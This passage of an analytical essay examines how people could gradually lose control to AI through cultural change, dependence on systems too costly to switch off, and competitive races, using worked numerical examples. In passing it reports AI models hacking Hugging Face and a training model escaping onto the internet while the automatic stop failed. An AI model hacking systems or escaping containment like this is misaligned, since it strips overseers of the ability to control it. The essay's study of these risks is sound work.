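Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that people can keep formal power after real power has gone elsewhere. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, but today the king has almost no say in them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* attracted two very different explanations of how the kings lost their real power.

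One reader attributes monarchs' loss of power mainly to violence. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was guillotined. On this reading, later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what might happen otherwise. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others, which would involve power-seeking AI, not obedient systems.

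The other explanation is that kings and aristocrats read their critics and came to agree with them. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and many of them argued for giving the people more power. Some aristocrats were sincerely convinced and gave up more than they had to. This is much closer to the cultural pathway, with AI in the place of the commoners. The reader who suggested it thinks persuasion mattered less than the threat of revolution, and sees two differences from the past that make the future less worrying.

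First, wit was scarce. The French court put up with Voltaire because none of the writers who flattered it was as funny. AI could make good writing so cheap that this scarcity would no longer matter. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of what AI wrote, that could still be more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it might be just as entertaining as the rest. But readers would have to find it, so much would depend on the systems that choose what people see. An AI representative, meaning an AI aligned to one person, could search on that person's behalf, although it would start from tastes that the culture had already shaped.

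The second difference is that Voltaire was right about many things, including that parliaments govern better than absolute monarchs. But people may later regret giving up power, even if open debate persuades them to do so only when they should, as the reader hopes. The English abolished their monarchy in 1649 and restored it in 1660 because a general with an army backed the restoration and Parliament invited Charles II home. If people gave up control to AI and later changed their minds, they would need somebody who still had the power to return control to them.

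## Pathways through dependence: when switching off costs too much

A minister who has the legal right to switch an AI off, and whose voters want her to, may still leave it running because stopping it would hurt people more than its faults do. In the dependence pathway, institutions reach this point through steps that each seem sensible at the time.

As the AI took over the benefits agency's work, the agency stopped replacing caseworkers who retired and let its paper procedures go out of date. The housing, tax and health offices then began to take their figures straight from the agency's AI, so they would stop if it did. By that point no minister would accept even a week's outage. The contractors who ran the system and the officials who had built their careers on it then argued against every alternative and persuaded parliament to make uninterrupted service a legal duty.

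### When stopping is worth it

A principal who wants the best result for the public should switch a system off only if

*H* > *O* + *R*,

where *H* is the expected harm of letting it continue, *O* is the cost of the outage, and *R* is the cost of rebuilding some other way to do the work.

Suppose the agency's AI has a fault that wrongly takes an average of $5,000 each from 40,000 disabled people a year, and nobody can repair it while the system runs. The harm is $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years. Whether the minister switches the system off depends on when someone finds the fault.

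| | Three years after automation began | Fifteen years after |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of continuing for ten years (*H*) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of the outage (*O*) | $0.2 billion | $4 billion |
| Cost of rebuilding (*R*) | $0.4 billion | $6 billion |
| Total cost of switching off | $0.6 billion | $10 billion |
| Best choice | Switch off | Keep running |

In year 3 most of the caseworkers are still there and could take over within weeks. In year 15 the agency would have to recruit and train thousands of people, write new procedures and untangle itself from three other departments. Rebuilding alone would cost three times as much as the harm from the fault, so the minister would leave the system running even if the outage did no harm. She would have good reason to stop it only if the fault hurt more than 200,000 people a year. Her switch still protects the public against a disaster,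 but the institution can do far more harm than in year 3 before anyone has good reason to use the switch.

The choice of ten years as the period for counting harm matters a great deal. A minister who looks only as far as an election in four years counts $0.8 billion of harm. Over fifty years the harm reaches $10 billion, which equals the cost of switching off in year 15. Because the harm continues and the shutdown happens once, people who cared equally about every future year would switch the system off even in year 15. Anyone who argues that the loss of control is permanent therefore has to explain why people never do this. People might discount the future. At 4% a year, a harm of $200 million a year forever is worth only $5 billion today (0.2/0.04). Or the cost of switching off might keep rising. In the example it rose by $9.4 billion in twelve years, about four times as fast as the harm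 built up, so each minister faced a worse choice than the one before.

### How people lose the skill

Some of the best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, when they were using AI for other patients. The doctors may have become less attentive, but a change in the mix of patients or the season could also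 explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the less experienced doctors, this rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. For the experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7% to 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. They suggest that the Polish result may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. However, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period, and doctors who are still learning tend to improve anyway, which could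 hide a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI later did better, but their study covered only six doctors.

So the evidence that people lose skills by working with AI is weak, and they may soon recover any they lose. But all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, whereas the agency's caseworkers stopped assessing claims and then retired. How long it takes to replace them depends on how many experts are left. Suppose each expert can train two people a year, and the new people can train others a year later, so that the number triples annually. The agency would have 5,000 experts within three years if it started with 500, but would need just over five years if it started with 20. If no experts were left, somebody would have to reconstruct the work from records.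 An aligned AI could help by explaining its rules and testing recruits, but the recruits might then learn its mistakes too.

Money could be a bigger obstacle than time. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "capacity cascade", in which each crisis uses up emergency funds and takes analysts away from long-term work. Eventually so little human ability remains that rebuilding it would have to compete for money with the next crisis and with an AI that already does the job. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to challenge decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real institutions. Sahoo also argues that rational institutions would not pay to rebuild, but governments do sometimes pay for things they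 hope not to need. Since the oil crisis of the 1970s, most members of the International Energy Agency have had to keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

### What outages cost

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that several large computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified messages. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide. More than 450 million people use the Microsoft service, and the email outage lasted 19 hours, according to *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and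 Travel* (McMillan, 2026).

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. But AI played an indirect part in at least one. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and the director of national intelligence said the rush to fix them had kept some of the National Security Agency's systems from restarting.

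The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives a better idea of the cost of switching off. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

These failures support the claim that outages are expensive, but they are a poor guide to the cost of switching off a faulty AI. In each case engineers wanted the same system back, so they had almost nothing to rebuild, and most services returned within hours or days. A minister who stops an AI because it treats people badly can't simply turn it on again. The British Library was in a more similar position after criminals attacked its computers in October 2023. It couldn't restore some of its old software, because the suppliers no longer supported it or it wouldn't run on new machines. Readers waited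 about eleven weeks for even a basic version of the online catalogue.

Connections between systems can also slow recovery. When Facebook's network failed for about six hours in October 2021, the failure also broke the internal tools its engineers would normally have used to fix it. If the benefits agency needs tax records to restart, and the tax office needs benefits records, each will be waiting for the other.

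### Who defends the system

Ministers never know the true cost of switching off, so people with a stake in the system can exaggerate it. In year 3 of the example, they would have to exaggerate it more than threefold to change which choice looked best. If the true cost had risen to $1.5 billion by year 8, overstating it by 50% would be enough. Lobbying would therefore matter most in the middle years, when switching off was still the better choice, but only narrowly.

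*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of scientists used similar tactics to help tobacco and energy companies delay regulation, by stressing what researchers did not yet know. A contractor with its own AI could produce such doubts much faster, and that AI could be aligned and still argue for whatever suited the contractor. The motive may also change. Officials who at first only want to avoid a shutdown during a difficult winter may come to defend the system for its own sake, even as its faults get worse.

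Australia's government defended an automated welfare system, later known as Robodebt, for about four years. The system, a simple program rather than AI, wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people by assuming that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, but officials kept using it until November 2019, when a legal challenge was about to succeed. The case shows that officials can defend a harmful system for years even when nobody depends on it. Still, they could stop this one easily because it collected debts, so no claimant went without a payment when it ended.

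### Why a laboratory can stop more easily

OpenAI has stopped work on its most advanced AI twice in 2026. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, it paused many research jobs and checked them one at a time before restarting them, which OpenAI says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came after a model in training found a way onto the internet. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), an article in the Beijing News, reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but that the automatic stop failed and staff took two and a half hours to halt the job by hand. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

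OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. But someone must first make that decision, and in September the staff were unsure whether to pause. Under rules the company had announced in August, its teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The benefits agency's minister could have an equally fast switch and still take years to decide whether to use it.

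A failure of the central system also stops the models. That is a sensible default in a laboratory, where stopping is nearly always safe, but people get hurt if a benefits agency simply stops. When a laboratory pauses training, most of the burden falls on the company that made the decision. The public waits a little longer for a better product, but nobody loses a service they already rely on. Fortune reported that work on products for customers continued during the August pause.

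Italy's ChatGPT ban is a better comparison. The country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. People coped, but ChatGPT was only four months old and they still knew how to work without it, so the ban resembles year 3 at the benefits agency. No government seems to have switched off an AI service that millions of people had relied on for fifteen years.

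### Replacing one system at a time

A sceptic can object that if AI systems accept shutdown, people can change or replace them one by one while the others keep working. The minister could move 1% of claimants to a new system, compare the results, and then move 10%. The old system would keep paying everyone else, so there would be hardly any outage. AI could also write and test the replacement. If these steps brought the total cost below $2 billion, the minister's best choice in year 15 would again be to switch off the faulty system.

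The method of replacement matters a great deal. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system almost all at once, and up to 1.9 million of them had trouble getting into their accounts. The failure cost the bank about £330 million.

The minister would still depend on AI after such a replacement, but dependence alone wouldn't mean she had lost control. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people who delegate decisions may keep effective decision rights and the option of replacing whatever they delegated to. People can't do without electricity, yet governments still decide how to generate it. Even a system that is very hard to replace may do as people wish. The American tax agency has spent decades trying to replace software from the 1960s that holds taxpayers' records, while Congress has kept changing the tax rules.

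This objection defeats any argument that rests only on the harm of switching everything off at once. A defender of the pathway also has to show that partial replacement would fail. The systems might be so interdependent that a new one could work only by copying the old one's rules, including the harmful ones. Officials might be unable to tell whether the new system was better without asking an AI that had the same fault. They might also fear falling behind rivals during the changeover. These problems are all possible, but each would have to last as long as the supposed loss of control.

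Spare systems help only if they don't share the main system's faults. Suppose the main system and the spare each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that both systems have one in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If a fifth of the faults come from a model that both systems use, the chance is about 1 in 500. Buying the spare from a different company would reduce this risk, unless that company had trained its model on the first company's output.

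A fallback can be much cruder than the system it replaces. If the AI stopped, the agency could pay everyone the same amount as last month. If 1% of its nine million claimants had a change in their circumstances each month, 90,000 payments would be wrong after one month and about 540,000 after six. That would be bad, but pensioners would still have money, and the government would have six months to find something better. Anyone who argues that the AI couldn't be switched off because the outage would be unbearable has to explain why nobody prepared even this fallback.

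People also need to practice using fallbacks. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it within about six hours by working the switches by hand. They could do this because the grid still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. The benefits agency's spring test shows that the AI will stop, but not that anyone can manage without it. A more useful drill would be to switch the AI off in one district for a week and have people assess the claims.

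The agency could have kept 500 caseworkers for this purpose. At $80,000 each, they would have cost $40 million a year, or $480 million between years 3 and 15. That is about a twentieth of the rise in the cost of switching off over the same period. A finance ministry would still be tempted to cut them, because it would save the money at once and the harm might never come. Sahoo proposes giving such work a budget that only a supermajority can change. The loss would be permanent only if every government for decades refused to spend the money, even after an outage had frightened its voters.

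## Pathways through competition and failed coordination

Suppose the finance ministry had kept paying for the 500 caseworkers, and the minister could switch off the benefits agency's AI for a month without much harm. She could use her veto freely, because pensioners can't take their claims to a rival agency. But if a bank, a chip maker or an army stops its AI, or merely slows it down to check its work, a rival that never does so may take its customers or its territory. People everywhere might see this happening and know that they would all be better off if they stopped together, but still never manage to agree.

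### A contest between two teams

In the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's defenders described two competing teams of people and AI, each with its people in charge at the start. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same thing, but only in ways that are sure to keep them in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicts that team A will survive but its people will no longer be in power. Team A's AI can use any plan available to team B's AI, as well as plans that push people aside, so it should never do worse.

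A critic of the paper replied that rivals often both survive, and that it would be more useful to ask how much power B loses relative to A and whether the loss continues. The critic also thought B's people should seek as many resources as possible, on average, under their own control, rather than demand certainty.

In the critic's version, A and B are companies about to build very powerful AI, and governments do nothing. A wants the AI systems descended from its own to have power, whether or not people control them. B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every point in that range equally likely.

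If researchers have solved alignment, B's AI can seek power in exactly the same way as A's, then defer to B's people about what to do with the resources in the long run. It also has to keep those people alive, but that would take very few resources. So B has almost a 50% chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

If researchers haven't solved alignment, B spends a month on safety work that A skips, and the critic guesses that this work succeeds half the time. B now wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which is true in two of the six months in the range. The chance that B wins and its people stay in control is therefore

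2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6,

a third of what it was before. But in this case B's people lose because they couldn't align their AI in time and A's people didn't care, which is a familiar story about misaligned AI. If A's people did care, both companies could take the month together. Neither would lose its place in the race, and the chance that the winner's people stayed in control would be one in two.

The figure of almost 50% matters most for an argument about obedient AI. It suggests that keeping people in charge requires almost no sacrifice once the AI is aligned, but the defender disputes this.

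### Paying once or paying forever

The two sides disagree mainly about whether B pays for human control once or has to keep paying. Suppose A and B start with equal resources. If B loses 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as A, it will always have about 47% of the total (0.9/1.9). If B's resources instead fall 2% further behind A's every year, its share after *n* years is

0.98^*n* / (1 + 0.98^*n*),

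which is 27% after 50 years, 12% after 100 and less than 2% after 200. If AI made competition so fast that the same gap opened every week, B would be down to 27% within a year.

The defender expects the cost to continue because, even when an AI is aligned, people can't trust it without good evidence, and gathering that evidence is expensive for every new system. People who release a system because it seems fine will beat people who check. An obedient AI might even offer to build a company a successor that will make it win, while saying openly that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A company that accepted seven such offers would have less than an even chance of still having aligned AI (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), but in the meantime it would have beaten its more careful rivals.

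The critic thinks that a single delay to align AI systems could be enough, because once those systems are actively trying to keep people in power, they can do most of the work of aligning the next generation. The critic concedes that values might drift unless people keep accepting delays to prevent it, but wouldn't call that gradual disempowerment. In the critic's own model, however, repeated delays would soon end B's lead. B's chance of still being ahead is one in three after one month of delay, one in six after two, and zero after three.

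It also matters whether people use their veto or merely have one. A shareholder can let AI run a company unsupervised and still receive the profits. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that he could compete perfectly well by letting his AI make him as much money as possible without ever checking in with him, so competition gives nobody a reason to let AI own the money. Keeping a veto without using it puts people at almost no competitive disadvantage, but it gives them very little control if using it would always set them too far behind.

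Using the veto occasionally might not cost much either. Suppose two companies start with equal capital, earn 10% a year on it and reinvest everything, but the second loses 0.2% of its profits because people sometimes overrule its AI. After a century, the second company would still have about 49.5% of their combined capital. The veto would make a company uncompetitive only if people used it often, slowly or badly.

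### Whether people improve on the AI when they overrule it

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two working together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together improved the results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks.

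Those experiments used AI that is now very old, and many of them let people change any answer they liked. Courts provide a closer parallel to a veto. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The rest did better than the algorithm. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) similarly found that managers who more often went against the results of a job test hired people who left sooner.

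People do catch some errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were more likely to override the tool when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

In a newer trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4. Access to the model barely improved their diagnoses, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is several generations old, so doctors would probably find fewer mistakes to correct in today's models.

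So where AI is better than people at a task, overruling it usually makes the results worse, which supports the claim that a veto is uncompetitive. But these studies measured how well people achieved a fixed goal, such as the right diagnosis, and people need a veto most when they want to change the goal. When the minister orders gentler assessments, she is changing the goal, and an experiment that scored her by the old rules would count her order as a mistake. A market similarly penalizes a company whose directors give up some profit for a good reason.

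A veto can also help an organisation compete. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then the firm had lost about $440 million, and it had to merge with a rival the next year. A firm able to stop the software in one minute would have had a large advantage.

### How much steering AI still needs

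As long as AI does worse without people to steer it, companies that remove those people will lose ground to competitors that keep them, so competition protects human control. This protection is probably disappearing fastest in software. In a trial that the research group METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. That August, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to AI. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

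These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. An AI can write all of a program while a person decides what it should do, rejects two versions and approves the third. To judge the pathway, we would need to know how often people intervene and how much worse the result would be if they didn't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs and how well people oversee its actions. Even with those measures, we wouldn't know whether companies would benefit from removing the people involved.

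### From falling behind to losing control

A team whose share of total resources falls to 12% may still control everything it owns. If A's resources grew by 10% a year and B's fell 2% further behind A's each year, B's people would still be about 1,800 times richer after a century. An account of this pathway therefore has to explain why organisations that fall behind disappear.

Companies disappear when they go bankrupt. In one example from the debate, a company spends $5,000 a month on a human worker and another $5,000 on five AI workers who can each do as much as a person. A rival spends the same $10,000 a month on ten AI workers. Investors prefer the rival, which cuts its prices until the first company has to close.

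The critic accepts that everyone might lose their jobs in this way, but points out that people would still own the rival. Its owners could afford to support everyone else, since feeding all of humanity costs around 1% of the world's economic output. Another participant objects that people want to live as comfortably as they do today, which takes more like 100% of today's output. But if the economy grew a hundredfold, that would be only 1% of the new output. The most dangerous time would be earlier, when AI could already do people's jobs but the economy hadn't grown enough to make everyone cheap to support.

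The same participant then applied the argument to countries. A country that supports its people might lose to one that spends everything on power, but if that support takes only 1% of output, this wouldn't happen quickly. Suppose two countries start with equal output and could each grow by 10% a year by reinvesting everything. The one that supports its people would grow by 9.9% and still have about 48% of their combined output after a century. Countries also disappear much less often than companies. Few have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and a country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger enemy. To win, a ruthless country would need to turn a small lead into a decisive military advantage, which very capable AI might make possible.

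David Duvenaud expects competition to weaken human control from inside each country. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025, he predicted that politicians would promise to keep humans in the loop and then drop the promise, because keeping it would make the country too ineffective. Angry voters would elect someone else, who would face the same pressure and do the same, so elections would not change the policy.

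Duvenaud also compares the owners of an automated economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land and political connections and were well placed to see what was happening, but they mostly didn't share in the new wealth. One exception was the Duke of Bridgewater, who opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester and became one of the richest men in England. People with aligned AI to invest for them might copy their rivals' methods more easily than most aristocrats could. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument against people keeping some small income from the machine economy forever, but he thinks they would be very vulnerable.

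### When everyone sees the problem

Competition can take control away from people only if they keep competing. Suppose two countries have automated most of their companies and ministries. Each can either show restraint, where its people stop AI systems when they need to check or change them, or race, where its people never stop them. The table gives one country's score for each combination of choices, and the other country's scores follow the same pattern.

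| | The other shows restraint | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Show restraint** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Truthful AI advisers could explain the table to both leaders, but the scores would stay the same.

Human control can be lost even if neither leader wants that. Each might plan to use automated organisations to win the contest while the other uses its veto, and to start using its own veto once it is safely ahead. If both leaders plan this, neither gets safely ahead, so neither starts using its veto.

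The outcome can change if they play repeatedly, because each can punish the other for racing. Let *δ* be the weight a leader gives to the next round compared with this one. If both countries always show restraint, each gets a total of

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

A country that races gets 5 in the first round, but only 1 in each later round if the other country then races every time. Its total is 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when *δ* is 0.5 or more. For a leader with a *δ* of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and racing is worth 14.

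Now suppose the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round, perhaps because one side wins for good. The next round is worth half as much to the leader, so *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Restraint is now worth about 5.5 points and racing about 5.8, so cooperation breaks down. A leader who believes, even wrongly, that the next generation of AI will settle the contest has the same reason to race.

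### Whether a few leaders could agree

Davidson thinks the leaders would probably manage to cooperate. By his count, only dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. They would meet repeatedly, governments could regulate the companies, and AI could help with the negotiations. All of these people would want to keep their power, and he finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would collectively let themselves lose it.

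The number of parties matters. If each had a 97% chance of keeping a promise for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them kept it would be 89% with four parties but only 54% with twenty. When Davidson argues against his own view, he imagines about twenty leading companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of officials and executives with a say. In this scenario, some of them refuse even good deals because they think the other side has done something unforgivable.

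Even a small group has to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and one defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that there is usually no obviously correct way to do it. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to two countries together. The leading country wants 7 because it has more to give up, and the other wants 5 because it thinks an equal split is fair. Their claims add up to 12, so they reach no deal, although each would be better off accepting the other's terms than getting nothing.

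In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan faced this problem with battleships and agreed to limit their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. The agreement stopped a very expensive race, but many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty shows that three rivals can agree on an unequal division and keep to it for over a decade, but preventing a permanent loss of control would require them to cooperate for much longer.

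An AI's promises are harder to verify than the number of battleships a country has. Davidson explains that before one country's AI can confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise, it has to inspect the other AI's training data and code for anything hidden. The other country won't allow this because the inspecting AI hasn't been verified either and might pass on what it learns, so each country needs the other to allow an inspection first.

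Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If a country can race for *k* rounds before the other notices, restraint pays only when

*δ*^*k* ≥ 0.5.

With a *δ* of 0.9, cooperation survives if cheating takes six rounds to discover (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53) but not if it takes seven (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Detection can be slow even when cheating leaves evidence in the atmosphere. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer, did not fall as expected after 2012. Scientists reported this in 2018, others traced much of the gas to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. An AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, though its chips and electricity use are hard to hide completely.

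Leaders may also care less about the future than their countries do. Suppose a president has a 20% chance of leaving office each year and cares only about what happens before then. If each round lasts a year, a *δ* of 0.9 becomes 0.72. That is still enough for cooperation if the president's rivals would notice cheating within two years (0.72² ≈ 0.52), but not if they would take three (0.72³ ≈ 0.37).

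One defender of the paper worries that people with this attitude will put pressure on everyone else. If some leaders give up control in the distant future in exchange for power now, the others must match them or lose before that future arrives. Davidson considers a similar bargain, in which a group raises its relative status by 5% over twenty years and adds 1% to the risk of catastrophe afterwards. If fifty groups took it and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39%. Their gains would also cancel out, since groups that all rise by the same amount don't rise relative to each other. Davidson expects people with long and very comfortable lives ahead of them to refuse such bargains.

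Davidson's argument is strongest if a few people with secure positions can observe one another well, and much weaker if they think someone is about to win outright. AI might help them find a fair division or design better inspections, but the AI systems that negotiate will have a tolerance for risk that developers may have fixed years earlier for other purposes.

### Why a single failure isn't enough

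For people to lose control permanently, coordination must fail every time, or keep failing until something else makes it impossible. If people had a 3% chance each year of reaching a lasting agreement, they would have about a 95% chance of reaching one within a century. If the yearly chance instead started at 5% and halved every decade, they would have about a 47% chance of never reaching one.

Anyone who argues that failed coordination could lead to a loss of control needs to explain why agreement gets harder. For example, lobbyists with a stake in the automated economy might grow richer, or the public might lose the means to make leaders negotiate. But a frightening accident could suddenly make agreement much easier.

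Rivals can stop together quite reliably when someone has set the rule beforehand and can enforce it. If the main American share index falls 7% in a day, American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes, as they did four times in March 2020. No trader lost business to a rival by stopping, because the rivals had to stop too. The companies that build AI have no comparable body that can make them all stop.

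### The attempt to slow down together in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma and reported that about 40% of the stock market was now tied to AI.

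Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Antitrust law may stand in the way. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordination would need an antitrust exemption and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company wouldn't wait for one. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the alleged victims are paying subscribers.

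AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That suspicion is reasonable because an agreement among the leading companies to hold back their products could protect their profits as well as the public.

On 30 November, OpenAI made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Besides the risk of AI that disobeys, OpenAI warns that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits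 on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

OpenAI wants the limits to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. It says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". In the critic's model of two companies, where either could be up to three months ahead, an eleven-day pause would cut a company's chance of winning from 50% to about 44%. A company could accept one such pause, but not one every month.

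The proposal leaves the hardest parts of an agreement open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The height of the first limit would also affect which companies gained. A limit just above the best current model would make the leader wait while the others caught up, while a much higher one could let the leader keep its advantage for longer.

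OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own results the week before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. This is a small-scale example of the disclosure to rivals that makes countries refuse inspections.

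Anthropic answered within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures on pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. Cooperation can start this way in a repeated game, when one side takes a small risk and the other reciprocates. But Kaplan also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of limits would have to make up for them. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

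Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The measure also has odd loopholes. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was.

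Outside inspectors could close some of these loopholes. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk staff, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. This partly addresses the problem of who inspects first, because a neutral inspector has less reason to pass secrets to a rival. But the inspectors depend on the companies for access, and a company that decided to race could withdraw it.

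A law could make restraint compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine worth more than 2 points for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did. But a government can fine only the companies it governs, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Congress could end the race between the four companies in the lawsuit without ending the race between the United States and China.

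## Testing a case against well-advised people who want to keep power

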